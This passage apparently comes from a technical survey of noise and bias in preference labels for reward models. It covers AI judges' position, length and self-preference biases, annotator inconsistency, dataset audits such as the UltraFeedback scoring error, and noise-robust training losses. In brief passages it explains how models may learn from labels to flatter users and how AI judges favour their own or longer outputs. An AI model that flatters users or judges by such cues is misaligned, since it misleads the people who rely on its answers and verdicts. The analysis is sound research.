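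Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from different priorities. Gemma-3-27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. But the 85.9% agreement covers only questions on which each judge gave a definite answer that stayed the same when the order of the responses was swapped. When the judges disagreed on the winner, only about a fifth of the questions met that condition. Agreement was also much lower on some important qualities, such as factual accuracy (64.2%).

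### Biases of AI judges

Position bias is the easiest to measure, because a researcher can swap the two responses and ask the judge again. In the advert study, swapping them changed the verdict in 31.4% of comparisons on average, and in 24.4% for the most stable judge. Some of these changes may be random, since each order was run only once. Very small judges can be much more biased. Cao and colleagues found that two Qwen models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters picked the second response about 80% of the time when asked about one quality at a time.

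A position bias mostly affects close pairs. Ai and colleagues add it to the Bradley-Terry model as a constant $\delta$:

$$\frac{P(\text{A wins})}{P(\text{B wins})} = \frac{v_A}{v_B}\,e^{\delta}$$

Here A is the version shown first, and $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the strengths of the two versions. If the strengths are equal and $\delta$ is 0.5, A wins 62% of the comparisons that have a winner. If B is nine times as strong, the same bias raises A's share only from 10% to 15%. Asking in both orders, as Bansal and colleagues did, cancels a constant bias.

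Length and style are harder to isolate because a longer answer may be better. The clearest evidence of a style bias in AI judges is the rewriting experiment by Tripathi and colleagues. Length bias is less consistent. In *DSArena*, people chose the wordier report 2.9 percentage points more often than the AI judges did. The judges favored signs of work more strongly than people did. They chose the agent with more tool calls 67.9% of the time, compared with 60.6% for people, and the one with more generated files 71.7% of the time, compared with 64.9%. Judges may rely on these counts, which are easy to read off a transcript, instead of checking the analysis.

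An AI judge may also favour its own outputs. One likely reason is familiarity, since a model generates text to which it assigns high probability. Labels based on perplexity are an extreme case, because they would nearly always favour the model's own response, whatever its quality.

*Preference Leakage* (2025) extends the problem to related models. A team often fine-tunes a small model on answers written by a stronger one. If the stronger model or a relative of it then acts as the judge, it may score the small model too highly for the style it inherited. To detect this, a team can compare the judge with an unrelated judge of similar ability. In an invented example, if the related judge prefers the small model's responses 58% of the time and the unrelated one 50%, leakage could account for up to 8 percentage points. The effect will depend on the models, so a team has to measure it on its own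 responses.

Judges also differ in how readily they decline to choose. When Cao and colleagues counted "no clear difference" as an answer, kappa was only 0.43 for questions about single qualities and 0.49 for overall choices. The judges agreed much more on how two responses differed than on whether they differed at all.

Many AI ties also result from a rule that researchers set. In the dementia-care study, two average scores counted as a tie if they differed by no more than 0.05. A wider threshold would have produced more ties from the same scores.

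### Biases of human annotators

People seem less sensitive to position. The students in the HH-RLHF experiment preferred the first response in 43% of cases and the second in 37%. But the first responses also earned more top ratings when students saw them alone (23% against 16%), so Dsouza and Kovatchev attribute the gap to response quality.

In *DSArena*, people had a stronger preference than the AI judges for faster agents and for reports with more pages and figures. Checking the calculation behind a figure takes more time and skill than looking at the figure.

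Fatigue can make such shortcuts more tempting. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) list fatigue and misread guidelines among the human problems that AI judges avoid, although they don't measure either. Tired people who guess add random label errors, while those who pick the longer or better formatted response add bias. A team can look for both by comparing labels from the start and end of each session. Attention checks, which Ai and colleagues used to filter their human labels, catch people who have stopped reading but not people who read and then take a shortcut.

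Limited expertise has a similar effect, because an annotator who can't check a claim has to go by how it sounds. In one HH-RLHF conversation, a user asks how much shrimp someone with a shellfish allergy can eat. The assistant cites a medical academy and lists exposure levels of about 6, 36 and 180 shrimp. The answer is wrong and dangerous, but a computer science student may not realise this because it sounds precise and confident.

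Annotators can favour responses that agree with the user for the same reason. If a user states a mistaken belief and the annotator shares it, a response that agrees with the user will look correct. This may be one way models learn from human labels to flatter users. Adding annotators with the same background won't remove this bias, because they are likely to share the belief.

### Why the kind of error matters more than the agreement rate

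In this invented example, each of 1,000 pairs has one response that is longer than the other, and the longer one is better in exactly half of the pairs. A person picks the wrong response in 25% of all pairs, at random. An AI judge also picks the wrong response in 25% of all pairs, but it makes errors only when the shorter response is better. The last row assumes a second person who makes random errors at the same rate as the first.

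| | Person | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 750 | 750 |
| Labels that favour the longer response | 500 | 750 |
| Agreement with a second person | 62.5% | 62.5% |

The human and AI labels are equally accurate and agree equally well with people, but only a reward model trained on the AI judge's labels learns that longer is better. The majority choice of five people with this accuracy would be wrong only 10% of the time, while five identical verdicts from the judge would leave all 250 errors in place. If a team adds 9,000 of these AI labels to 1,000 human ones, 72.5% of the combined set will favour the longer response.

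Real errors are less tidy, but data from Cao and colleagues allow a rough check. The researchers kept each judge's answers to the 87 questions but reweighted them to match a dataset's labels as closely as possible. Reweighting should remove disagreement that comes from stable priorities and leave random label errors. For Kimi K3, the most accurate judge, it raised agreement with the human labels in HH-RLHF only from 64.2% to 65.1%. On Nectar, a dataset labelled by AI, agreement rose from 60.5% to 75.2%. Nectar's labels also tend to favour wordier responses.

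The contrast fits the idea that AI labels contain more systematic bias, but it doesn't hold in every case. Kimi K3's agreement with the human labels from MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, rose from 72.8% to 81.2%, so human labels can also have strong patterns. Part of any gain may also come from pairs for which the judge had named no winner, since these counted as misses.

Using several AI judges helps less than their number suggests, because they make many of the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine judges on a text-classification task. The number of independent votes that would be equally informative is

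$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ the average correlation. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 in total, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The task was not preference labelling, so the exact figure may not carry over, but any scheme for weighting judges has to allow for such correlations.

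The advert study has a similar example with preferences. When adverts carried no label, people liked them best late in the answer, but seven of the eight AI judges preferred them after the end of the answer. A majority vote of all eight was still less accurate than the small model trained on human labels.

An AI label is more likely to match human judgment when several AI judges agree on it. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), people checked 50 pairs of grammar corrections on which three AI judges agreed and 50 on which they split. Where the people reached a consensus, the AI label matched it 77.4% of the time for the unanimous pairs and 57.9% for the split ones. The gap is uncertain because the sample is small, and nearly a quarter of the unanimous labels went against the human consensus.

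### Testing whether an AI judge can replace an annotator

The alternative annotator test, which Calderon and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives a yes-or-no result on whether an AI judge can reasonably replace a human annotator. It requires at least three people to label the same set of about 50 to 100 items.

1. Set one person's labels aside.
2. On each item, measure how well that person's label matches the remaining people's labels, and do the same for the AI label.
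3. Calculate $\rho^f$, the share of items on which the AI label matches at least as well as the person's, and $\rho^h$, the share on which the person's matches at least as well as the AI label. Equal matches count towards both.
4. Test whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the lower cost of AI labels. The researchers use 0.1 when the annotators are crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
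5. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose the AI label matches better on 13 of 100 items, the person's label matches better on 12, and the two tie on the other 75. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.88 and $\rho^h$ is 0.87. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.15, the *t* statistic is about −3.2, and the AI judge wins against this person.

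In the original experiments, at least one judge passed on nine of ten datasets. No judge passed on the tenth, MT-Bench, which was the only dataset in which annotators compared chatbot conversations. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority on 68% of MT-Bench items. The models tested are now old, and a newer judge might do better.

Large annotation projects rarely have the same people label every item. Omar and colleagues therefore designed a version that ignores who gave which label. It draws three human labels per item, calculates alpha for the whole set, replaces one of the three with the AI label and calculates alpha again. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items. The judge passes if, in at least about 95% of them,

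$$R_m - R_h + 0.1\,(1 - R_h) > 0$$

where $R_h$ is the agreement of the all-human panel and $R_m$ that of the mixed one. On MultiPref, where $R_h$ is 0.28, the judge may lower agreement by up to 0.072. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.33, while GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.24. That loss is within the allowance on average, but the test also requires it to stay there across the resamples.

With a standard prompt, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, across 20 datasets. The count rose to 95 when each judge used its best prompt, though trying more prompts also gives a judge more chances to pass by luck. On an image-recognition dataset with known answers, 8 of the 9 setups that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

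Both tests become hard to interpret when people disagree. A good judge may fail the original test because the remaining annotators are too inconsistent to match. The newer test's allowance grows with human disagreement, and in simulations a judge that answered at random began to pass once alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using their test only if alpha is at least 0.2, which rules out most of the preference datasets they examined.

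A judge can also pass by agreeing with the majority. On DICES-350, a set of safety judgments about chatbot conversations, four judges passed when the researchers pooled all the annotators. Only Gemma-3-12B passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

Neither test can detect an error that the judge shares with the annotators, and both can miss a bias that the annotators don't share. The length-biased judge in the invented example agrees with people exactly as often as they agree with each other, so with enough items it would pass both tests, even though three quarters of its labels favour the longer response. To find such a bias, a team has to compare how often people and the judge choose the response with a given feature, as *DSArena* does for tool calls and length.

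## Audits of released preference datasets

Public preference datasets usually have only one label per item, so their users can't check whether several annotators agree. Audits have to look instead for labels that don't fit the rest of the data, or for the few cases in which a person judged the same thing twice.

### Labels that a classifier can't predict

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding label errors, on five datasets.

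| Dataset | Source | Labels checked | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People (Reddit votes) | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

Cleanlab compares each label with the prediction of a classifier, in four steps:

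1. Train the classifier on part of the data and predict the labels of the rest. Repeat with other splits until every item has a prediction from a classifier that never saw its label.
2. For each label $j$, average the predicted probability of $j$ over the items that carry it. This average is the threshold $t_j$.
3. Count an item as suspect if it carries another label but its predicted probability of $j$ is at least $t_j$.
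4. Use these counts to estimate how many labels are wrong, and flag about that many, starting with the strongest contradictions.

Suppose a classifier gives responses labelled "good" an average probability of 0.70 for "good". A response labelled "bad" is then suspect if the classifier gives it 0.85, but not if it gives it 0.60.

A flag means that the classifier predicted a different label. The label may be wrong, or the annotator may have noticed something the classifier did not detect. Pan and colleagues call the flagged share an estimated noise ratio, but they report no human check of the flagged items.

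The highest rates probably reflect the classifier's errors more than the annotators'. If a dataset has two equally common labels, a classifier that has learned nothing will contradict about half of them, however accurate the labels are. SHP's rate of 47.77% is close to that. Votes on Reddit also depend on things the text doesn't show, such as when someone posted a comment.

For HH-RLHF, the problem may come from converting pairs into labels. Pan and colleagues don't describe this step, but 321,600 is exactly twice the 160,800 pairs in the dataset's training set, which suggests that they labelled each response separately as chosen or rejected. A response that lost to an excellent one would then count as bad, even if it was better than the winner of another pair, so even perfectly accurate comparisons would produce labels that a classifier can't predict.

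The low rates are also hard to interpret. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the classifier had to predict how harmful a response was, which is often obvious from the text. For HelpSteer, the researchers split helpfulness scores into two labels, and the split seems to have been very uneven. Their basic reward model had a mean squared error of 0.083 on HelpSteer and explained 8.7% of the variance in the test labels. The variance was therefore 0.083 / (1 − 0.087), or 0.091, which corresponds to a split of about 90 to 10. A classifier that always predicted the more common label would contradict only about a tenth of the labels.

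Cleanlab can also miss a systematic bias. If an AI judge always prefers the longer response, a classifier can easily learn that pattern and predict the judge's wrong labels as confidently as the right ones. Pan and colleagues took the low rates for HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF as evidence that these labels could serve as ground truth. But UltraFeedback's original release had a serious scoring error, which people found by reading the data.

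### The UltraFeedback scoring error

*ULTRAFEEDBACK*, the paper that introduced the dataset, describes more than a million pieces of GPT-4 feedback on 250,000 conversations. Each response had ratings for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness, and a written critique with an overall score of up to 10. A team at Hugging Face used the overall scores to make preference pairs, then trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a small chat model, on them with DPO.

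In November 2023, Argilla, a company that makes annotation software, sorted the pairs by the chosen response's score and read the ones at the top. Some responses with a perfect 10 had very negative critiques. According to the bug report by dvsrepo (2023), *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score*, responses that had earned the lowest scores were recorded with high ones. Argilla first found hundreds of cases and then traced the problem to about 2,000.

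Two thousand errors would be less than 1% of the 250,000 responses, but they can affect a larger share of the preference pairs. A response wrongly scored 10 is nearly always the highest-rated of the four for its prompt, so it becomes the chosen response in the pair. Argilla's *Notus 7B v1* page lists 63,600 rows in the company's version of the dataset, so 2,000 errors on different prompts would affect about 3% of the pairs. In those pairs, training would favour a response that GPT-4 had considered terrible.

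Argilla made new pairs from the average of the four separate ratings instead of waiting for corrected scores, and the chosen response changed for about half of the prompts. The scoring error affected about 3% of pairs at most, so it can account for only a small part of this. GPT-4 often gave its highest overall score and its highest average rating to different responses, even when the overall scores were recorded correctly. If the two scores had been unrelated, this would have happened 75% of the time. Ties for the highest score may explain some of the changes.

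Argilla then trained Notus-7B in the same way as Zephyr, changing only the preference data.

| Benchmark | Zephyr-7B-beta | Notus-7B |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (win rate) | 90.60% | 91.42% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 7.34 | 7.30 |
| Seven academic benchmarks (average) | 52.15 | 52.89 |

The chat results are nearly equal: Notus's lead on AlpacaEval is about seven answers out of 805. The academic average includes TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and other researchers found that UltraFeedback contained prompts from it. Without TruthfulQA, Notus's lead on the academic average grows from 0.7 to 1.4 points.

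Even a clear improvement wouldn't have shown how much correcting the error helped, because the new scoring rule changed far more pairs than the error had affected. Measuring that would require a third model, trained on the overall scores with only the 2,000 cases corrected. Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1* leaves open whether the corrected overall scores would work better than the average ratings.

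Even when scores are recorded correctly, combining several qualities into one label remains a problem. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) rescored 500 random UltraFeedback pairs with other reward models. Two general-purpose scorers agreed with the dataset's choice on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, but a scorer trained on safety data agreed on only 45.2%. The paper concludes that the labels reflect a particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety. However, 45.2% is close to the 50% expected by chance, so the labels may mostly be unrelated to safety. For many ordinary prompts, neither response is unsafe, so the safety scorer has little basis for choosing between them.

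### People who contradict themselves

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether human labels always express a preference. They draw on 1960s survey research in which people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many seemed to have had no opinion and to have answered only because someone asked. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

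PRISM looked for people who had rated nearly the same exchange twice and given scores at least 15 points apart. It found 136 such pairs among 683 candidates, or 20%. Only 65 of the 136 had the same response both times, and only 44 of those also came from the same model. The other differences may be reasonable reactions to different text. The 44 exact repeats are better evidence of inconsistency, but an error rate can't be calculated from them because the paper doesn't report how many exact repeats received similar scores.

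The researchers sorted these 44 cases into four categories and proposed a way to handle each:

| Category | Cases | Example | Proposed handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no preference but answers anyway | 25 | The same polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the person forms a view on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the label cautiously |
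| Measurement artefact: the person misreads the task or the response | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference, though it may be unsettled | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Train on it and preserve differences between people |

The categories are useful because they call for different remedies. Adding more annotators won't help if nobody has a preference between two greetings, and discarding a disputed political judgment may remove a real difference of opinion. But the counts are weak evidence of what the annotators were thinking. The researchers assigned the categories partly by topic, so they classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. PRISM also shows people several responses together at the start of a conversation. Someone might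 score the same greeting differently because the alternatives were better or worse, as in Hsee's dictionary experiment.

PluriHarms compared ratings of prompts that made the same request in different words. Across three pairs of prompts, 70.8% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. The share more than 30 points apart was 24.2% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one person rated 100 and 0, and 5.0% for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives. Nobody rated an identical prompt twice, so random error could account for some of these differences.

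### How removing annotators changed the harm labels

Ghafouri and colleagues next tested what happens to the PluriHarms labels if a team removes inconsistent annotators. Because there were no repeated prompts, they measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm. Three AI models assigned the themes, and the researchers kept only the assignments on which all three agreed. For person $a$ and theme $t$, the measure is

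$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within } t}{\text{average variance of random sets of } a\text{'s ratings}}$$

with random sets of the same size as the theme. A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts.

Careful judgment can look like inconsistency on this measure. Suppose two people rate five privacy prompts. One gives 95, 90, 100, 95 and 90, and the other gives 10, 30, 90, 60 and 20. If random sets of ratings have a variance of 1,000 for both people, dividing the variance of each person's five ratings by 1,000 gives ratios of about 0.01 and 0.86. The second person looks much less consistent, but may have noticed that some of the prompts are harmless.

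The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the other half. The average of all annotators lies about midway between the two halves, so removing the less consistent half would raise it by only about 6.6 points. The paper's abstract mistakenly describes the full 13.19-point gap as the shift that filtering causes.

To test whether filtering raters would change labels, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five people and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, 17 got a different label when panels came from the more consistent half of raters instead of from everyone, and 11 did when panels came from the less consistent half. The paper reports that filtering changes the majority label for 18.6% of prompts but doesn't show the calculation. This figure may combine the two tests, since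 17 + 11 is 18.7% of 150. In practice, a team would remove only the less consistent half, which changed 17 labels, or 11.3%.

Some of those 17 changes might be due to chance, because removing any half of the annotators can change the majority label of a prompt with an average rating near 50. Removing random halves would show how many changes to expect by chance, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

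### Testing annotators with repeated, reworded and reordered items

A team that collects new labels can measure inconsistency directly. Ghafouri and colleagues propose three main tests:

- **Repeated items.** The annotator judges the same item again, after at least 20 others and preferably in another session. Large differences suggest a non-attitude or careless work.
- **Reworded items.** The annotator judges the same content with a differently worded prompt or question. "Is this response helpful?" can become "Does this response assist the user effectively?" Adding "and complete" to a question about accuracy would change what it asks, so it isn't a valid test.
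- **Reordered items.** The annotator compares the same two responses in the opposite order. A different choice suggests position bias or a lack of effort.

The consistency score is the share of repeated items that receive the same answer. The researchers suggest counting two ratings as the same if they are within 15 points on a 100-point scale, or within one point on a 5-point scale. For a choice between two responses, the annotator must pick the same one again, which someone who guesses will do half the time.

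The cheapest version repeats 5% to 8% of items. If five people each label 2,000 items at $0.50 a label, repeating 5% adds 500 labels and $250 to a $5,000 budget. The researchers recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough only to catch very poor work. If a person matches their own answer 80% of the time, the margin of error on that figure is about 18 percentage points with 20 repeats and about 8 with the 100 repeats per person in the budget example.

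Adding reworded items raises the cost by an estimated 15% to 25%, although the increase in the researchers' example is 7% to 10%. A team can keep the cost low by showing different versions to different annotators, which requires no extra labels. It can then measure whether the wording changes the average answer, but not whether it changes one person's answer.

None of these tests can detect a consistent misunderstanding. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can pass every test while judging different qualities. To find such differences, a team has to interview annotators or check whether some groups interpret particular items differently.

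### Whose views a filter removes

Filtering annotators by consistency can also change whose opinions the labels represent. In PluriHarms, the less consistent annotators were more permissive, with a correlation of −0.65 between an annotator's inconsistency and average harm rating. Removing them would make the dataset stricter, and a model trained on it might refuse more requests.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, sex, politics and other personal characteristics explained almost none of the inconsistency. The filter therefore probably wouldn't remove any one demographic group, although a sample of 97 people is too small to rule out small effects. It would still remove a point of view, because permissive and strict people can belong to the same demographic group.

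Whether this is a loss depends on why the inconsistent annotators gave lower ratings. They may have had no real opinion and answered at random. Random answers on this scale average 50, which would lower the ratings of very harmful prompts, so removing them would lose nothing. But the Goldman Sachs questions suggest that few people answered everything at random, because the average harm rating on those questions was only 6.2. Even if everyone else had given a 0, at most about 12% of annotators could have been guessing. People may still have guessed on the harder prompts.

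These annotators may instead have been permissive but imprecise. Someone who rates the same prompt 20 one day and 45 the next is inconsistent, but both times they consider it less harmful than someone who rates it 85. Averaging their ratings would reduce the noise and keep that opinion, which removing the ratings would discard.

To distinguish annotators who guess from those who are permissive, a team can compare their ratings on prompts that consistent annotators rate as harmless. Annotators who guess will rate these prompts too high, while permissive annotators will rate them low.

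## How contradictory labels affect training, in theory and in experiments

Removing contradictory labels discards data and can remove a point of view, so a team needs to know how much harm keeping them would do. In theory, this depends on the kind of error. Random errors weaken the preference a reward model learns between two responses but still leave the better one with the higher score, while a systematic bias can give the worse one the higher score. Experiments with deliberately added errors mostly support this, although real errors are less evenly spread than the added ones.

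### What the loss learns from a split vote

Suppose many people compare the two answers about onions, and a share $q$ of them choose B, the detailed one. Let $d$ be the reward model's score for B minus its score for A. The average pairwise loss over these labels is

$$L(d) = -q\,\log\sigma(d) - (1-q)\,\log\sigma(-d)$$

Labels for B push $d$ up, and labels for A push it down. The slope of the loss is $\sigma(d) - q$, so the pushes balance when $\sigma(d) = q$, which means

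$$d = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The reward gap settles at the log-odds of the vote share. If 8 of 10 people choose B, the gap settles at log 4, or about 1.39, and the reward model predicts that B wins 80% of the time.

In a reversal, each response gets one label, so the share is one half, the gap is zero, and the model learns that the responses are equally good. In a tie conflict, once the team drops the tie, the remaining label makes the vote unanimous, and the loss keeps falling however large the gap grows. A tie conflict therefore produces a stronger training signal than a reversal, even though it is a milder contradiction.

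Most pairs in real datasets have only one label, but gaps stay finite because training stops and because the model uses the same parameters for every pair. Sharing parameters means that a label on one pair also affects the gaps the model learns for similar pairs. If 80% of the labels on thousands of similar pairs favour the more detailed answer, the model learns a gap of roughly 1.39 in favour of detail. The calculations below assume unlimited labels, so a trained model only approximates their results.

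### Random errors shrink the gap

Now suppose that a share $p$ of people prefer B, but each label has a probability $e$ of recording the wrong response. The observed share for B is

$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p)$$

If $p$ is 0.8 and $e$ is 0.2, the share falls to 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. The gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, but B stays ahead. Rearranging the formula shows why:

$$q - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

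Random errors in a fraction $e$ of the labels multiply the majority's lead by $1-2e$, which is positive as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. If exactly half are wrong, the labels contain no information.

The table shows the effect of a 20% error rate on three pairs.

| People who prefer B | Gap without errors | Observed share for B | Gap with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
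| 80% | 1.39 | 68% | 0.75 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79.4% | 1.35 |

Large gaps shrink the most. Even if everyone prefers B, a fifth of the labels will favour A, so no gap can exceed 1.39. The model mainly loses the distinction between a slightly better response and a much better one.

The effect of smaller score gaps depends on how the team uses the reward model. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so shrinkage alone would not change which response is chosen. Reinforcement learning weighs the scores against a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and halving every gap has the same effect as doubling that penalty. A team can partly compensate by lowering the penalty, but this won't restore the relative sizes of the gaps.

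### Systematic bias can reverse the order

Suppose a dataset has 20% human labels and 80% AI labels. In one type of pair, one response is accurate and the other only sounds confident. Human labels favour the accurate response 70% of the time, and AI labels favour it 40% of the time. The combined share is

$$q = 0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.46$$

The gap is −0.16, so the reward model learns to score the confident response higher. Human labels alone would have given a gap of 0.85 in favour of the accurate response. For the accurate response to score higher, the team would need human labels to make up more than a third of the mixture.

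Collecting more labels from the same sources averages out random error but does not remove bias. If errors are random and 68% of labels favor the accurate response, the majority of 25 labels is wrong about 3% of the time, and the majority of 1,000 is practically never wrong. In the biased mixture, labels favor the wrong response on average, so the accurate response wins a majority only by chance, about a third of the time with 25 labels and less than 1% of the time with 1,000.

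*ABC-Align* (2026) simulates random annotator error and AI bias separately. Each response is a list of 20 numbers, and its true reward is a weighted sum of them. Annotators make errors because a new random amount is added to each comparison, while a biased AI teacher uses the wrong weights every time. Only the annotators' errors average out over many comparisons.

Human labels can have the same problem when annotators share a bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) predicts that biases from shared working conditions will be concentrated in certain kinds of prompts, which would make them hard to detect from an overall agreement rate.

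There is some evidence that trained reward models pick up such tendencies. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used pairs of responses that isolate one feature at a time, such as verbosity. On average, trained models favoured these features (a correlation of +0.36 with their choices), while people slightly disliked them (−0.12).

### Losses that correct for random errors

If a team knows the error rate, it can change the loss to undo the shrinkage. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed the loss

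$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(y_w,y_l) - \varepsilon\,L(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the assumed error rate, $L(y_w,y_l)$ is the ordinary DPO loss for the recorded label, and $L(y_l,y_w)$ is the loss for the opposite label. The same correction works for reward models.

To see why it works, write $L_+$ for the loss under the correct label and $L_-$ for the loss under the wrong one. The recorded label is correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, so the average of the robust loss is

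$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)L_+ - \varepsilon L_-\big] + \varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)L_- - \varepsilon L_+\big]}{1-2\varepsilon} = L_+$$

The $L_-$ terms cancel, and $(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2$ equals $1-2\varepsilon$. So, on average, training with the robust loss on faulty labels is the same as training with the ordinary loss on correct labels.

Label smoothing is an older and more cautious method. It adds the opposite label's loss instead of subtracting it:

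$$L_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,L(y_w,y_l) + \varepsilon\,L(y_l,y_w)$$

With a single label and $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, the gap settles at 1.39 instead of growing without limit, so the model can't become too confident about one label. But smoothing doesn't undo the shrinkage and in fact adds to it. For the pair with an observed share of 68%, the three losses give these results:

| Loss, with ε = 0.2 | Share for B that the model learns | Gap |
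|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68% | 0.75 |
| Label smoothing | 60.8% | 0.44 |
| Robust | 80% | 1.39 |

Both methods assume that every label has the same chance of being wrong, whatever the prompt and responses, and that this chance is below one half. With label smoothing, a poor guess of the error rate changes the size of the gap but not the order. The robust loss is much more sensitive to a poor guess. If the team assumes 40% errors when the true rate is 20%, the corrected share for B comes to 140%, and no finite gap can match it.

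The correction also can't recover the information lost to labeling errors. According to Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, robust DPO with an error rate of $\varepsilon$ needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels as ordinary DPO needs when every label is correct. That is 2.8 times as many at a 20% error rate and 25 times as many at 40%.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, use a different correction:

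$$L_{\text{unbiased}} = -\log\frac{e^{d}+a}{e^{d}+1}, \qquad a = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

In this formula, $d$ is the score of the recorded winner minus that of the loser. When the model strongly disagrees with a label, the slope of this loss is close to zero, so a label that looks like an error has little influence. With the correct $\varepsilon$, the loss also restores the gap of 1.39. The researchers argue that setting $\varepsilon$ too high does no harm, but their proof assumes that everyone would prefer the same response if nobody made mistakes. When opinion is really split 80 to 20, assuming an error rate of 30% instead of the correct 20% raises the learned share to 95% and the gap to 2.94.

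Vote shares alone can't show which error rate is correct. If 68% of votes favor one response, it may be that 80% of annotators prefer it and 20% of votes are mistakes, or that 68% prefer it and no votes are mistakes. Having the same annotators judge items twice gives better evidence of the error rate.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO by training GPT-2-large, a small and now very old model, to write positive film reviews. They used a sentiment classifier as the true reward and flipped 40% of the labels at random. The table shows the average reward after training, out of a maximum of 1.

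| Training method | Ordinary loss, correct labels | Ordinary loss | Label smoothing | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model and reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The robust loss recovered most or all of the lost reward, while smoothing helped in one case and hurt in the other. The test suited the robust loss very well because every label had the same chance of being flipped. The test also excluded pairs with nearly equal rewards, which people find hardest to label.

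### Experiments that add random errors

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) is an early study of how the rate of label errors affects the trained model. The researchers used a larger reward model to define the true preferences and added errors at rates from 5% to 50%. They then used DPO to train a model with 770 million parameters to summarise Reddit posts and to reply in conversations.

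Below a 30% error rate, each additional 10 points of error lowered the win rate against the model before DPO by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. DPO still improved the model slightly at a 45% error rate but made it worse at 50%. This fits the theory, in which labels preserve the correct order of responses on average as long as the error rate is below 50%, but detecting that order takes more data as errors increase. By the formula above, it takes about 6 times as many labels at a 30% error rate as it would with error-free labels, 25 times as many at 40% and 100 times as many at 45%.

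*Beyond Binary Preferences* reports a similar test on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained it as a reward model on HelpSteer2, whose human comparisons have seven levels, from "much worse" through a tie to "much better". They replaced some of the labels with random ones and used a loss designed for graded labels. RewardBench and RM-Bench measure how often a reward model prefers the better of two responses.

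| Labels replaced at random | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

A random label isn't always wrong, so the model may tolerate less error than it seems to. Of the seven levels, three favour each response and one is a tie, so a replaced label has the opposite winner three times in seven. Replacing half of the labels therefore reverses about 21% of them and turns another 7% into ties. With half replaced, accuracy on RewardBench's "Chat Hard" category, which has the more difficult chat comparisons, fell from 0.728 to 0.636, while accuracy on safety questions hardly changed.

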